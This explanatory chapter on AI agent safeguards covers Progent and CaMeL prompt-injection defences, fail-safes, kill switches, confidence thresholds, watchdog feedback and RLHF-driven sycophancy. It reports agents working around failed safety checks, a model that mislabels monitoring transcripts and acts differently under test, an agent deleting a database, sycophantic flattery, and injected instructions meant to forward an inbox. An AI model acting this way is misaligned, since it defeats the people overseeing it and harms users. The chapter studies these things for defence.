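Labels must also come from a source the agent's owner controls, because an attacker who can edit a tool's description could mark a dangerous tool as harmless. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are an easy addition to enforcement but can't replace it.

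### Progent: rules that cannot grow unnoticed

Shi and colleagues' system, Progent, puts an ordinary program between the agent and its tools. The program compares every tool call with a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules, because no person could write a separate list for every request. For the weekly to-do email, it works like this:

1. The model reads the user's request and writes a rule that allows the agent to search for that one email.
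2. The email arrives and asks for a summary on Slack. The model proposes rules for reading recent mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack. These would allow new calls, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes to allow posts to that name only. This removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
4. The agent reads the recent mail, including the injected instruction, and tries to forward the inbox to the attacker. No rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call.
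5. The agent posts the summary to Slack, as the user wanted.

The injected text could also fool the model that writes the rules into proposing permission to send email. To catch this, Progent uses a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules allows anything that another does not. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, a new set P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

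Any other change needs approval, either from a person or through settings chosen beforehand. The agent's permissions can therefore shrink automatically but cannot grow without approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and ASB, two collections of simulated office, banking and other tasks containing injected instructions. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent, compared with 1.0% when it was running. On ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. The agents performed their ordinary tasks about as well as before.

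These figures do not test the guarantee about growing permissions. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for more permissions, so the solver's warnings did not stop any attacks. The attacks mostly failed because the rules GPT-4o wrote did not allow them.

GPT-4o both wrote the rules and ran the agent, using separate copies for each. This worked well because the copy that writes the first rules receives only the user's request, which an attacker cannot change in this test, while the other copy reads different text. Those first rules alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Separate inputs would not help if the model misunderstood the request itself.

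### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, fixes the agent's steps before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the task of finding Bob's email address in a chat channel and sending him a message about a three o'clock meeting.

A planning model receives the user's request but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program to read the channel, extract Bob's address, and send the message. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and calls the tools. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the chat messages to another model, which has no tools and can only return an address.

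An instruction hidden in the channel therefore cannot add a step to the plan, but it can still make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL handles this by tagging each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before the interpreter sends the message, it checks the tags against a security policy, which might forbid sending to an address from an untrusted source. The planning and reading models could be copies of the same model, because the protection comes from limits on what each copy can read and do.

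*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo and that its agents complete a comparable share of tasks. This is strong evidence that CaMeL works for tasks like those in AgentDojo, but its fixed plan is a disadvantage when the request leaves the steps open. For example, a plan written before the agent opens a weekly to-do email cannot include a Slack summary that only the email mentions. Progent can handle this case by requesting more permissions, but it then relies on whoever approves them.

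CaMeL also checks each tool call separately as the plan runs, which makes it hard to express rules about the whole plan. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a security team requires every incident ticket to be resolved or passed on before the agent finishes. Their extension, CaMeLoT, maps every path the plan could take and checks these paths before any tool runs. If a plan would disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval, the checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the planning model can add the missing step.

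### What permissions cannot reach

A company can't revoke what a model learned in training the way it can revoke an agent's access to a database. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent email can still write one after losing its email tool, and a user can copy the text and send it. Progent covers only tool calls, so it does not stop attacks on the text an agent writes for its user. A malicious document could, for instance, lead an agent to give bad financial advice without making a forbidden call.

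General skill also gives an agent more ways to use the tools it has. Cursor deleted PocketOS's database with a single web request and the right token, so hiding a "delete" tool from it would not have prevented this. A limit has to apply at a point every request passes through, such as Railway's own servers, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires.

An agent can also do harm with only the access it needs. Shi and colleagues mention attacks that trick an agent into favouring the attacker's product over other valid options. An agent shopping for its user must be able to buy something, and no rule about tool calls distinguishes a fair choice from a manipulated one. Iyer and Babu add that an agent can call a permitted tool with the wrong details, such as an incorrect payment amount, and that tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

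### The cost of tighter limits

Strict rules sometimes block legitimate actions. If a CaMeL policy rejects every address from an untrusted chat channel, it also rejects Bob's real address, because the tag records where the address came from, not whether it is correct. CaMeLoT can also reject safe plans because it assumes a loop might run any number of times. Handwritten rules introduce mistakes of their own, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes about Progent.

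Asking a person to decide reduces wrong refusals but takes up their time. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, 6% of rule changes needed approval, and Luo and colleagues' system asked the user in 6.8% of sessions. At 6.8%, a company whose agents run 10,000 sessions a day would get about 680 requests. People who see hundreds of harmless requests may start to approve them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. They would then approve an attacker's request along with the others, and Progent's guarantee would provide little protection.

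Limits also make agents slower or less useful, and users respond by granting more access than necessary. At PocketOS, the token with full access was also the easiest one to create. Iyer and Babu make the trade-off explicit by putting a price on risk. Their system compares different ways of completing a task and chooses the one with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk.

A read-only tool adds 0 to the risk score, a tool whose effects the user can reverse adds 1, and a tool with irreversible or external effects adds 4. The operator chooses λ, the weight on risk. At the usual setting of 2, an irreversible action counts as much as eight extra steps, so the system takes a safe route unless it is at least eight steps longer. At 0.5, the same action counts as much as two extra steps, and at 0 the system takes the shortest route.

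## Fail-safes: stopping, safe states and self-reported doubt

Permissions limit what an agent can do in normal operation, and fail-safes limit the harm when something fails. The term "fail-safe" means different things in computer security and engineering, and a design can meet one definition without meeting the other.

### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

In computer security, a fail-safe default refuses access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965 (reprinted in Levchenko 2017, *Principles*). They argue that designers should have to justify allowing access rather than refusing it, because they will think too little about some objects in any large system, and the software should keep people out of anything nobody has considered.

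In engineering, a fail-safe puts a broken system into a safe state, a condition it can stay in without causing harm. An elevator's brakes stop the car when the cables lose tension, and a fuse melts and breaks the circuit when the current gets too high.

The two can conflict, as with the electronic door lock in a power cut, but a design can sometimes serve both. The quiz for *Safe Design Principles* describes a cockpit door that stays locked unless the pilot lets someone in, which is a fail-safe default. The cabin crew have a code that opens it if the pilot does not answer within a set time, for example after losing consciousness.

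Engineers also distinguish safeguards by what happens to the guarded action when the safeguard breaks. Suppose the program that checks a company's outgoing payments crashes. If payments stop, the program has failed closed, and if they continue unchecked, it has failed open. Failing closed is better only if stopping the payments does less harm than letting a bad one through.

An engineer's fail-safe has three requirements. An elevator meets all of them, but an AI agent may meet none.

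| Requirement | Elevator | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| A safe state exists | A cabin clamped to its rails cannot fall | Doing nothing can cause harm, for example in a moving car |
| Something detects the failure | The loss of tension itself releases the brakes | The agent may be confident in a wrong decision |
| Reaching the safe state does not depend on the failed part | The brakes work without the cables | The agent may decide for itself what to do after a check fails |

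### When stopping is dangerous

A chatbot that refuses a request usually leaves its user no worse off, but an agent that stops steering a fast car near an obstacle can cause a crash. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that most safeguards for language models don't account for this difference, because they detect and block a dangerous output without offering a safer action. Their alternative comes from control theory, the mathematics of how to steer systems such as robots and aircraft.

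They start with a set of failures *F*, such as all the situations in which the car has hit something. A function ℓ(*s*) measures how far the state of the world *s* is from failure, and it is negative once a failure has happened. The agent does not see the world directly, so *z* stands for its internal picture of the situation, and a policy π is a rule for choosing actions from that picture. The safety value of a starting situation is

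V(*z*) = max over π of [min over *t* ≥ 0 of ℓ(*s*ₜ)].

The inner part finds the closest that a given policy ever comes to failure. The outer part picks the policy that keeps the greatest distance. The safe set contains every situation from which at least one policy can avoid failure indefinitely:

Ω = {*z* : V(*z*) ≥ 0}.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second toward a wall, has no room to steer, and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the wall, its safety value is 20 metres, so it is in the safe set. At 30 metres, it has not hit anything yet, but its safety value is −10 metres and every action ends in a crash. A safeguard therefore has to intervene before the car is within 40 metres of the wall.

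The safeguard estimates Q(*z*, *a*) for each action *a* the agent proposes. This is the safety value of taking that action now and then acting as safely as possible. If Q is above zero, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a fallback policy replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. An ideal safeguard of this kind would intervene only when the agent's next action would make failure unavoidable.

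Pandya and colleagues approximated this with ReGuard, a version of a small Llama language model that they trained by trial and error in a simulator. In one test, several models steered a simulated car around obstacles using only written descriptions of the scene.

| What steered the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| A policy with exact knowledge of the simulated world | 85.2% | 13.2% |
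| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| A small model trained on a language model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

They then let other Llama models drive and used ReGuard only to correct them, and ReGuard produced more safe arrivals than any other safeguard they tried. A safeguard that could only stop the car had the lowest failure rate, but that rate is misleading because the simulation ended whenever the safeguard intervened, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Adding a separately trained recovery policy to that safeguard hardly helped, because the safeguard's monitor checked only one step ahead and often triggered recovery when no recovery was possible.

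ReGuard's monitor flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its fallback policy would have failed. The fallback policy is also a learned model that makes its own mistakes, although a designer could use a simple hand-written controller instead.

When an agent can only give advice, safety also depends on whether somebody follows that advice. Pandya and colleagues had ReGuard advise a driver played by another language model, which reduced the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver responded only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard received the correct manoeuvre in advance, so the experiment tested only how well it persuaded the driver.

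The method needs a simulator that reliably reports harm, and a fixed definition of failure. Car makers have such simulators, but building one for an agent that manages a company's email and contracts would be much harder. Pandya and colleagues tested the method on a simple online shop, where the agent had to remove items from a cart to get below a $50 budget. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the untrained version of the same model with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without special training, but eight carts are too few to rank the models.

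### Half-finished changes

Stopping halfway through a change can also be harmful. If an agent transferring money between two accounts stops after the withdrawal, the money has left one account without reaching the other. The safe state is either before the transfer starts or after it finishes, so the system needs a prepared way to undo a partial transfer.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines*, study this problem for software updates. A crash can leave a new version running although the log never recorded a successful update. Many web services let such a half-finished update continue, because an outage would usually cost more. Qin and colleagues call this failing open, and argue that it is the wrong choice for a robot, which might move its arm dangerously while its operators decide what to do. Their procedure works as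 follows:

1. Before changing anything, the system saves the old version and prepares the steps for restoring it.
2. It starts the new version on trial, with a deadline.
3. If an error occurs or the deadline passes without success, it restores the old version.
4. Only then does it write the outcome to the log. If the restoration failed, the log records that, so a person knows to intervene.

Qin and colleagues caused 600 failures under this procedure and 600 under one that failed open. The log matched the running version in all 600 trials under this procedure, but in only 200 under the other. That share is exactly one-third, which suggests that the result depended on which of the 12 test points the fault occurred at, so it is a poor estimate of how often real crashes would cause a mismatch.

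The procedure doesn't cover a crash of the whole computer during restoration. It also works only for changes that the system can reverse. An agent can restore an edited file but can't take back an email that someone has read. Designers can reduce this problem by putting irreversible steps last, after all the checks have passed.

### Stopping when confidence is low

Even if stopping is safe, something has to detect when to stop. Hendrycks suggests a component that tracks how confident an agent is in its decisions and stops it when confidence falls below a set level. Another component could estimate the probability that a decision will cause harm and stop the agent if that probability is too high.

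Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. The designer chooses a confidence threshold that stops 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones.

| | Goes ahead | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 855 | 95 |
| Wrong decisions | 10 | 40 |

The threshold reduces the number of errors from 50 to 10. It also halts 135 decisions, 95 of them needlessly, and someone has to handle each one. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, stopping 135 decisions would catch only about 7 errors.

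The trade-off gets worse as the agent improves. If only 5 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, the same threshold would stop 4 of them and about 100 correct ones. Reviewing 25 correct decisions for every wrong one could also lead to approval fatigue.

How well a confidence threshold works depends on how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. The same model usually produces both the decision and the confidence score, so both can be wrong at once. In the hospital example, the decision to delete the first backup rested on the false assumption that a second existed. The model would probably also report high confidence that the deletion was safe, and the threshold would not stop it.

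### What stated confidence measures

The easiest way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for one. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what these scores measure. The study had models answer a question and state their confidence. It later showed them their answer again and had them choose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

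Kumaran measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The result would be 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one. Across four models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, it was between 51% and 68% for stated confidence. Probabilities that Kumaran calculated from the model's output before it chose an answer did better, at 62% to 80%.

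Stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When models rated their confidence in words, the same measure was 5 to 26 percentage points higher for predicting this choice than for predicting correctness. Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that the output probabilities could explain. What remained still predicted the model's choice but barely predicted whether the answer was right. Stated confidence also predicted the choice better than correctness in four models that reason before they answer.

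A monitor should therefore read the probabilities directly where it can, but many companies do not give users access to them. The probabilities are also easiest to interpret when a model picks from a short list of options. An agent can write the same action in many ways, which spreads the probability among them.

### When mistakes become costly

How confident an agent should be before acting depends on the cost of a mistake. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, score a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −λ and a refusal to answer as 0. If a model is right with probability *c*, answering is worth *c* − (1 − *c*)λ on average. This is at least zero when

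*c* ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer when it is at least 50% confident. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the threshold should be 90%, and if it does a hundred times as much, 99%.

Wang and colleagues told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer and let them answer or abstain. The models almost never abstained, even with a penalty of 100 on very hard questions. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty either. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

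The researchers then applied the formula from outside, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer counted. This raised every model's average score on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three tests. But for penalties of 10 or more, all ten averages were still below zero, the score for refusing every question. This was mainly because the models were badly overconfident. For GPT-4.1 mini, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 84 percentage points.

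These results seem to conflict with Kumaran's, because his models did abstain, and their stated confidence predicted when. One possible explanation is that stated confidence predicts whether a model answers or abstains, but the confidence threshold for answering barely changes with the stakes. This is uncertain because the two experiments used mostly different models and asked for the decision in different ways.

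Newer models make similar mistakes when none of the available answers is right. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from American court opinions and asked which ruling a cited case supported. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, he replaced the correct ruling with a similar one from another case, so the right choice was "none of these". Six language models still picked a ruling in 38% to 86% of those questions. Most were small, cheap models running with little reasoning, and larger ones might do better.

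Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious one, Jev, wrongly picked a ruling on 30% of the questions that had no right answer. But it also abstained on 26.2% of the questions that did have one, compared with less than 8% for every ordinary language model.

Jev gave about 130 fewer wrong citations than Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of the ordinary models, but abstained unnecessarily at least 660 more times. Considering only these two kinds of error, Jev is the better choice if a wrong citation is more than about five times as harmful as an unnecessary abstention. That seems likely for a court filing, where a wrong citation can lead to a fine. It is less clear for an early search by a lawyer who will read the cases anyway.

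The two types of model can also check each other. When Demir accepted an ordinary model's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell by half, but more questions needed a person's attention.

### Training models to fall back

Ordinary training helps explain why models abstain so rarely. When reinforcement learning rewards only success, guessing always scores at least as well as saying "I don't know". *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a reward of 1 for success, *c* for a safe fallback and 0 for an error, with *c* between 0 and 1. A fallback might mean abstaining, restoring a database or handing the task to another model. With *c* = 0.8, an attempt earns more on average than a fallback only if its chance of success is above 80%, the same threshold as for λ = 4 in the formula above.

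Changing the rewards alone was not enough. In one test, a program in a maze could either find the exit or retreat to a nearby safe square. When retreating earned a reward of 0.4, standard training soon produced a program that always retreated, and when it earned 0.1, the program stopped retreating almost entirely. Training compares different outcomes, and a program that nearly always retreats produces too few other outcomes to learn from.

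Arora and colleagues therefore maximised a different quantity, where *p*ₛ is the probability of success and *p*ₑ the probability of error:

(1 − *c*) log *p*ₛ + *c* log(1 − *p*ₑ).

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. A program that always retreats has almost no chance of success, so the first term becomes very negative and training keeps pushing the program to attempt the task.

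On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, this method reduced a small language model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of problems it solved fell by 3.1 percentage points. If the original model attempted every problem, it solved about 21%, while the modified model solved about 18% and abstained on about 73%. In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, the same kind of training increased successes and reduced errors.

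These results suggest that models abstain poorly partly because of how developers train them, and that developers can improve this. However, the method requires a program that can tell success from error during training. A program can do this in mathematics and games, but it cannot check the results of many of the decisions for which people most want a fail-safe.

### When the protection itself fails

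An agent often has to complete a safety step before acting, such as scanning a file before uploading it. If the scanner fails, the agent should find an equivalent check or stop. But in many systems the agent itself chooses what to do next, and its aim is to finish the task.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often agents drop a required protection when a service fails. Seven models worked on 12 tasks that involved editing files, uploading them or querying databases. Each task required a protection, such as keeping a copy of a file before changing it. The researchers made some services fail temporarily, then checked what happened to the files and data instead of relying on the agents' reports.

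When the service that provided the protection failed, agents went on to act without it in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 runs with random faults. Part of the difference is because agents encountered the random faults less often. In 39 of the 50 runs where agents acted without the protection, they still completed the user's task, so a test that checked only the final result would have missed the problem.

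Even with every service working, agents acted without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs, so the faults were not the main cause of missing protection. Each model had 36 runs in which the protective service was due to fail. GPT-4.1 mini skipped the protection from the start in 25 of them, while DeepSeek Flash kept it in all 36.

Clearer error messages did not reliably help. In a second experiment with four models, agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when the message stated plainly that the check had failed, and in 48 of 142 when it left the result unknown. In 68 runs, agents went ahead even after a tool had verified that the protection was missing. The agents had the information they needed but treated the failed check as an obstacle to work around. Agents in earlier experiments had similarly switched to more powerful tools after an error.

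Ma and colleagues then moved the decision outside the agent. Their program, ARGUS, attaches each safety requirement to the action it protects. An upload requires a valid scan, whichever tool the agent uses. Before a file is changed, there must be an exact copy of the original, made with any tool. ARGUS checks these conditions again just before the action, in case a file has changed since the scan.

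In a separate test of 864 runs, agents lost a protection 97 times, but never in the 576 runs that ARGUS controlled. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this is expected, because every protected action must pass through the software. ARGUS gives no protection against actions that take another route.

Blocking the unsafe action often left the task unfinished. When the protective service failed and the program only blocked the action, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks. When the program also explained which conditions were missing and how to meet them, the model safely finished 21 of 33. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. These explanations also give users less reason to turn the protection off.

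### Shutting down every instance

Hendrycks also proposes a kill switch that can shut off all instances of an AI system at once. This also has limits, though it may seem simpler than judging individual actions.

An off switch can stop a model completely only if its operator controls every copy. A company can stop a model on its own servers, but it cannot stop copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. Shutting down the model also does not undo what it has already done. An agent may have sent messages, changed passwords or started ordinary programs that keep running without it.

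A person may also press the switch too late. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. An automatic trigger could be faster, but it would sometimes shut down a healthy system. As hospitals, banks and other organisations depend more on a model, a false alarm does more harm and a careful operator will hesitate longer. A gradual shutdown could help by first blocking new tasks and giving running agents a short time to finish or reverse their work. A dangerous agent could use that time to cause more harm, so the operator also needs the option of an immediate stop.

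The agent must not be able to interfere with the switch. If it has administrator access to the computers that run the switch, a malfunction in the agent or an attacker who controls it could disable the switch. Least privilege can prevent this if the switch runs on separate computers with separate passwords.

When one model both does the work and supervises it, shutting down every instance also shuts down the judges that check other agents' actions. If those checks fail open, agents running on other models can act without supervision. If the checks fail closed, those agents stop too, even though nothing is wrong with them. An operator should therefore find out in advance which safeguards depend on the model and what will happen when they stop working.

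### Falling back to a weaker model

A system can also reduce its abilities without stopping. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that send certain requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), these include some requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities into another model. The user still gets a response, but from a model that is less able to help with the most dangerous tasks.

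Anthropic tested the effect on hacking. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tasks such as developing ways to exploit software flaws. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its safeguards detected the tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8.

A false alarm does less harm in this arrangement than when the system stops. In the earlier example, a threshold halted 95 correct decisions, and a person had to handle each one. A weaker model would still get many of those cases right, so a designer can be more cautious about which requests reach the stronger model.

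The arrangement is only as safe as the weaker model and the classifier that recognises dangerous requests. Any request the classifier misses still reaches the stronger model. The fallback also becomes more capable each time the weaker model is improved, so a company would have to test it again before using it for this purpose. The designer also has to decide what happens if the classifier stops working. The system could fail open, giving everyone the stronger model without this protection, or fail closed, sending every request to the weaker model until engineers repaired the fault.

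## Negative feedback and learning from failure

Negative feedback acts continuously, pushing a system back whenever it moves away from the state its operators want. Unlike a fail-safe, which acts when something has already gone wrong, feedback can correct small faults before anyone has to stop the system, provided that it measures the right thing and responds soon enough.

### The parts of a feedback loop

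A thermostat has all four parts of a feedback loop. The quantity it holds steady is the room's temperature, and its sensor is a thermometer. It compares the reading with the temperature the owner chose and corrects any difference by switching the heater on or off. The correction changes the next reading, which closes the loop.

Negative feedback opposes a change, while positive feedback adds to it. Hendrycks gives melting ice as an example of positive feedback. As the Earth warms, its ice shrinks and reflects less sunlight, so the Earth warms further.

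Dobbe, following Leveson, adds that a controller needs a model of how the system behaves. Without one, it can measure correctly and still act too strongly or at the wrong time.

### Strength and delay

Suppose a deviation *x* grows by 10% a step if nobody intervenes, and a controller subtracts 30% of the deviation it measures. If the reading is *d* steps old, the next deviation is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = 1.1*x*ₜ − 0.3*x*ₜ₋*d*.

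When the reading is current, *d* is zero and the deviation shrinks by a fifth at each step. The table shows how a deviation of 1 that appears at step 0 changes in simulations of this rule and a gentler one.

| Step | No correction | 30%, current reading | 30%, reading five steps old | 15%, reading five steps old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.33 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 18 | 5.56 | 0.02 | −2.24 | 0.55 |
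| 31 | 19.19 | 0.001 | 3.27 | −0.36 |
| 45 | 72.89 | below 0.001 | −4.80 | −0.08 |

With the old reading, the 30% correction makes the system's swings grow. At step 11 the deviation is almost zero, but the controller is still responding to the deviation of 1.47 at step 6, so it pushes the system far past the target. With half the correction, the system overshoots once by a modest amount and then settles.

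Delay therefore limits how strong a correction can be. With a current reading, any correction between 10% and 210% eventually brings the deviation to zero. With a reading five steps old, only corrections between 10% and about 24% work, and with a reading ten steps old, no fixed percentage works. For a simple controller like this one, a deviation that grows by a fraction *g* per step can be corrected only if the reading is less than 1/*g* steps old. If the deviation grows by half at each step, the reading can be at most one step old.

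### Watchdogs that limit an AI's power

Hendrycks proposes using negative feedback to keep AI systems from becoming too powerful to control. "Watchdogs" would monitor an AI for growing power or hazardous behaviour and trigger a response that weakens it. He leaves the details open, and they are much harder to work out than those of a thermostat.

| Part | Thermostat | Watchdog for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
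| Quantity | Temperature | Power, for example the computers, money and passwords the agent controls |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Server logs and account records, or a model that reads the agent's work |
| Comparison | The chosen temperature | A limit for each resource, which depends on the agent's job |
| Correction | Switching the heater on or off | Disconnecting the agent from the internet, resetting it to an earlier version, or using another AI to weaken it |

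Power has no unit of measurement, so a watchdog can only track proxies for it, such as computers and permissions. Ordinary software can count these quickly and does not share the agent's blind spots, but it would miss an agent that gained influence by persuading employees to act for it.

How fast feedback must be depends on how fast an agent's power could grow. If an agent could double the number of computers it controls every hour, the watchdog would need readings no more than about an hour old. A weekly safety review would be too slow for such growth, though it might be enough for an agent that slowly collects more permissions than it needs.

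The three corrections also have different weaknesses. Disconnecting an agent is quick but, like a kill switch, disruptive if the alarm is false. Resetting the agent restores its old weights but leaves it with any money or passwords it has gained, so the quantity that set off the alarm may not change. An AI strong enough to weaken another powerful AI would itself need monitoring. It might be better to first reduce the agent's spending limits and permissions in proportion to how far the quantity exceeds the alarm threshold, and to disconnect the agent only if that fails.

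Dobbe's list of control errors includes corrections that stop too soon. For instance, an operator might reconnect an agent before finding out how it obtained a password it should not have had.

### When the sensor is a learned model

Counting passwords does not reveal whether an agent is deceiving its user, so developers often have a language model read transcripts of the agent's work. The simple loop above shows two ways such a sensor can fail.

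A feedback controller may measure only part of the problem. If it removes 30% of the deviation it measures, but its sensor registers only a third of the actual deviation, it corrects 10% of the actual deviation, which is just enough to cancel growth of 10%. If the sensor registers less than a third, the deviation keeps growing even though the controller responds to every reading.

The sensor may also have a constant bias. If it always reads the deviation as *b* lower than it is, the loop settles at a real deviation of 1.5*b*, while the operators see a small, steady reading. Adding a second model as a sensor does not remove the bias if both models share it, as models often do.

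A model might even misreport deliberately. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in simulated workplaces and found models that mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. They also warn that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In that case, even an accurate sensor would measure the wrong behaviour.

### Training as feedback on a proxy

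Developers also use feedback to shape the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they would prefer. Training then makes answers that the reward model scores highly more likely. This feedback loop corrects faults that raters notice and dislike. But raters' preferences are only a proxy for the quality of an answer, so if raters favor answers with a fault, training makes that fault more common.

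Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of training, a response *y* to a prompt *x* ends up with probability

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)),

where π₀ is the model before training, *r* is the reward and β is the strength of training. In the simplest case, all answers that agree with the false belief earn Δ more reward than all answers that correct it. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βΔ).

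Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and agreeing earns one extra point of reward. Training with β = 1 raises the agreement rate to 54%, and β = 2 raises it to 76%. If correcting the user earns the extra point instead, agreement falls to 14% and 5%, respectively. The average reward rises in both cases, so a developer who watched only the reward could not tell whether agreement was rising or falling. The effect is small when the model almost always gives the same kind of answer before training, because training then has few answers of the other kind to select from.

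Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses higher average scores on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. More training pressure therefore cannot correct a faulty reward, though it does help where the reward is accurate.

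Checking whether raters agree with each other may not expose the bias because, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, raters who work under the same conditions may share it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response endorses a false belief. This requires a reliable detector of such responses, and they acknowledge that training could also exploit the detector's mistakes.

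### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described such a failure in detail after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may hold the false belief expressed in the prompt. They have not tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up button does collect ratings from the users who wrote the prompts.

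Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, but it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it had much the same bias as the new reward. The only warning came from some expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

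The correction came within days:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the release, and it finished on Friday.
- By Sunday, monitoring had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it.
- On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation for the model's sycophancy, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users can give a thumbs-up within seconds, but the harm from encouraging a bad decision may take weeks to appear. Fast feedback is little help if it measures something that changes long before the outcome that matters.

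OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. In some cases it also planned an earlier trial with volunteers who would give direct feedback. These changes add different ways to detect problems, which is a better remedy than collecting more thumbs-up ratings.

### Antifragility: learning from incidents

Antifragility is a slower kind of feedback, in which people investigate a failure and then change the system. Hendrycks suggests that an AI could do this itself by continuing to learn while in use, but he warns that it might also learn bad behaviour.

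His example is Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Tay was designed to learn from its conversations with users, and soon posted racist and sexist remarks. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that Microsoft's head of research apologised two days after the launch for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Tay adapted quickly, but it had no reliable way to separate what Microsoft wanted it to learn from what hostile users taught it.

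Most developers now make changes between versions, which gives people time to check them but adds delay. A harmless case from OpenAI, whose models increasingly mentioned goblins and other creatures in metaphors, shows how long this delay can be. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to score answers higher when they contained such words. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

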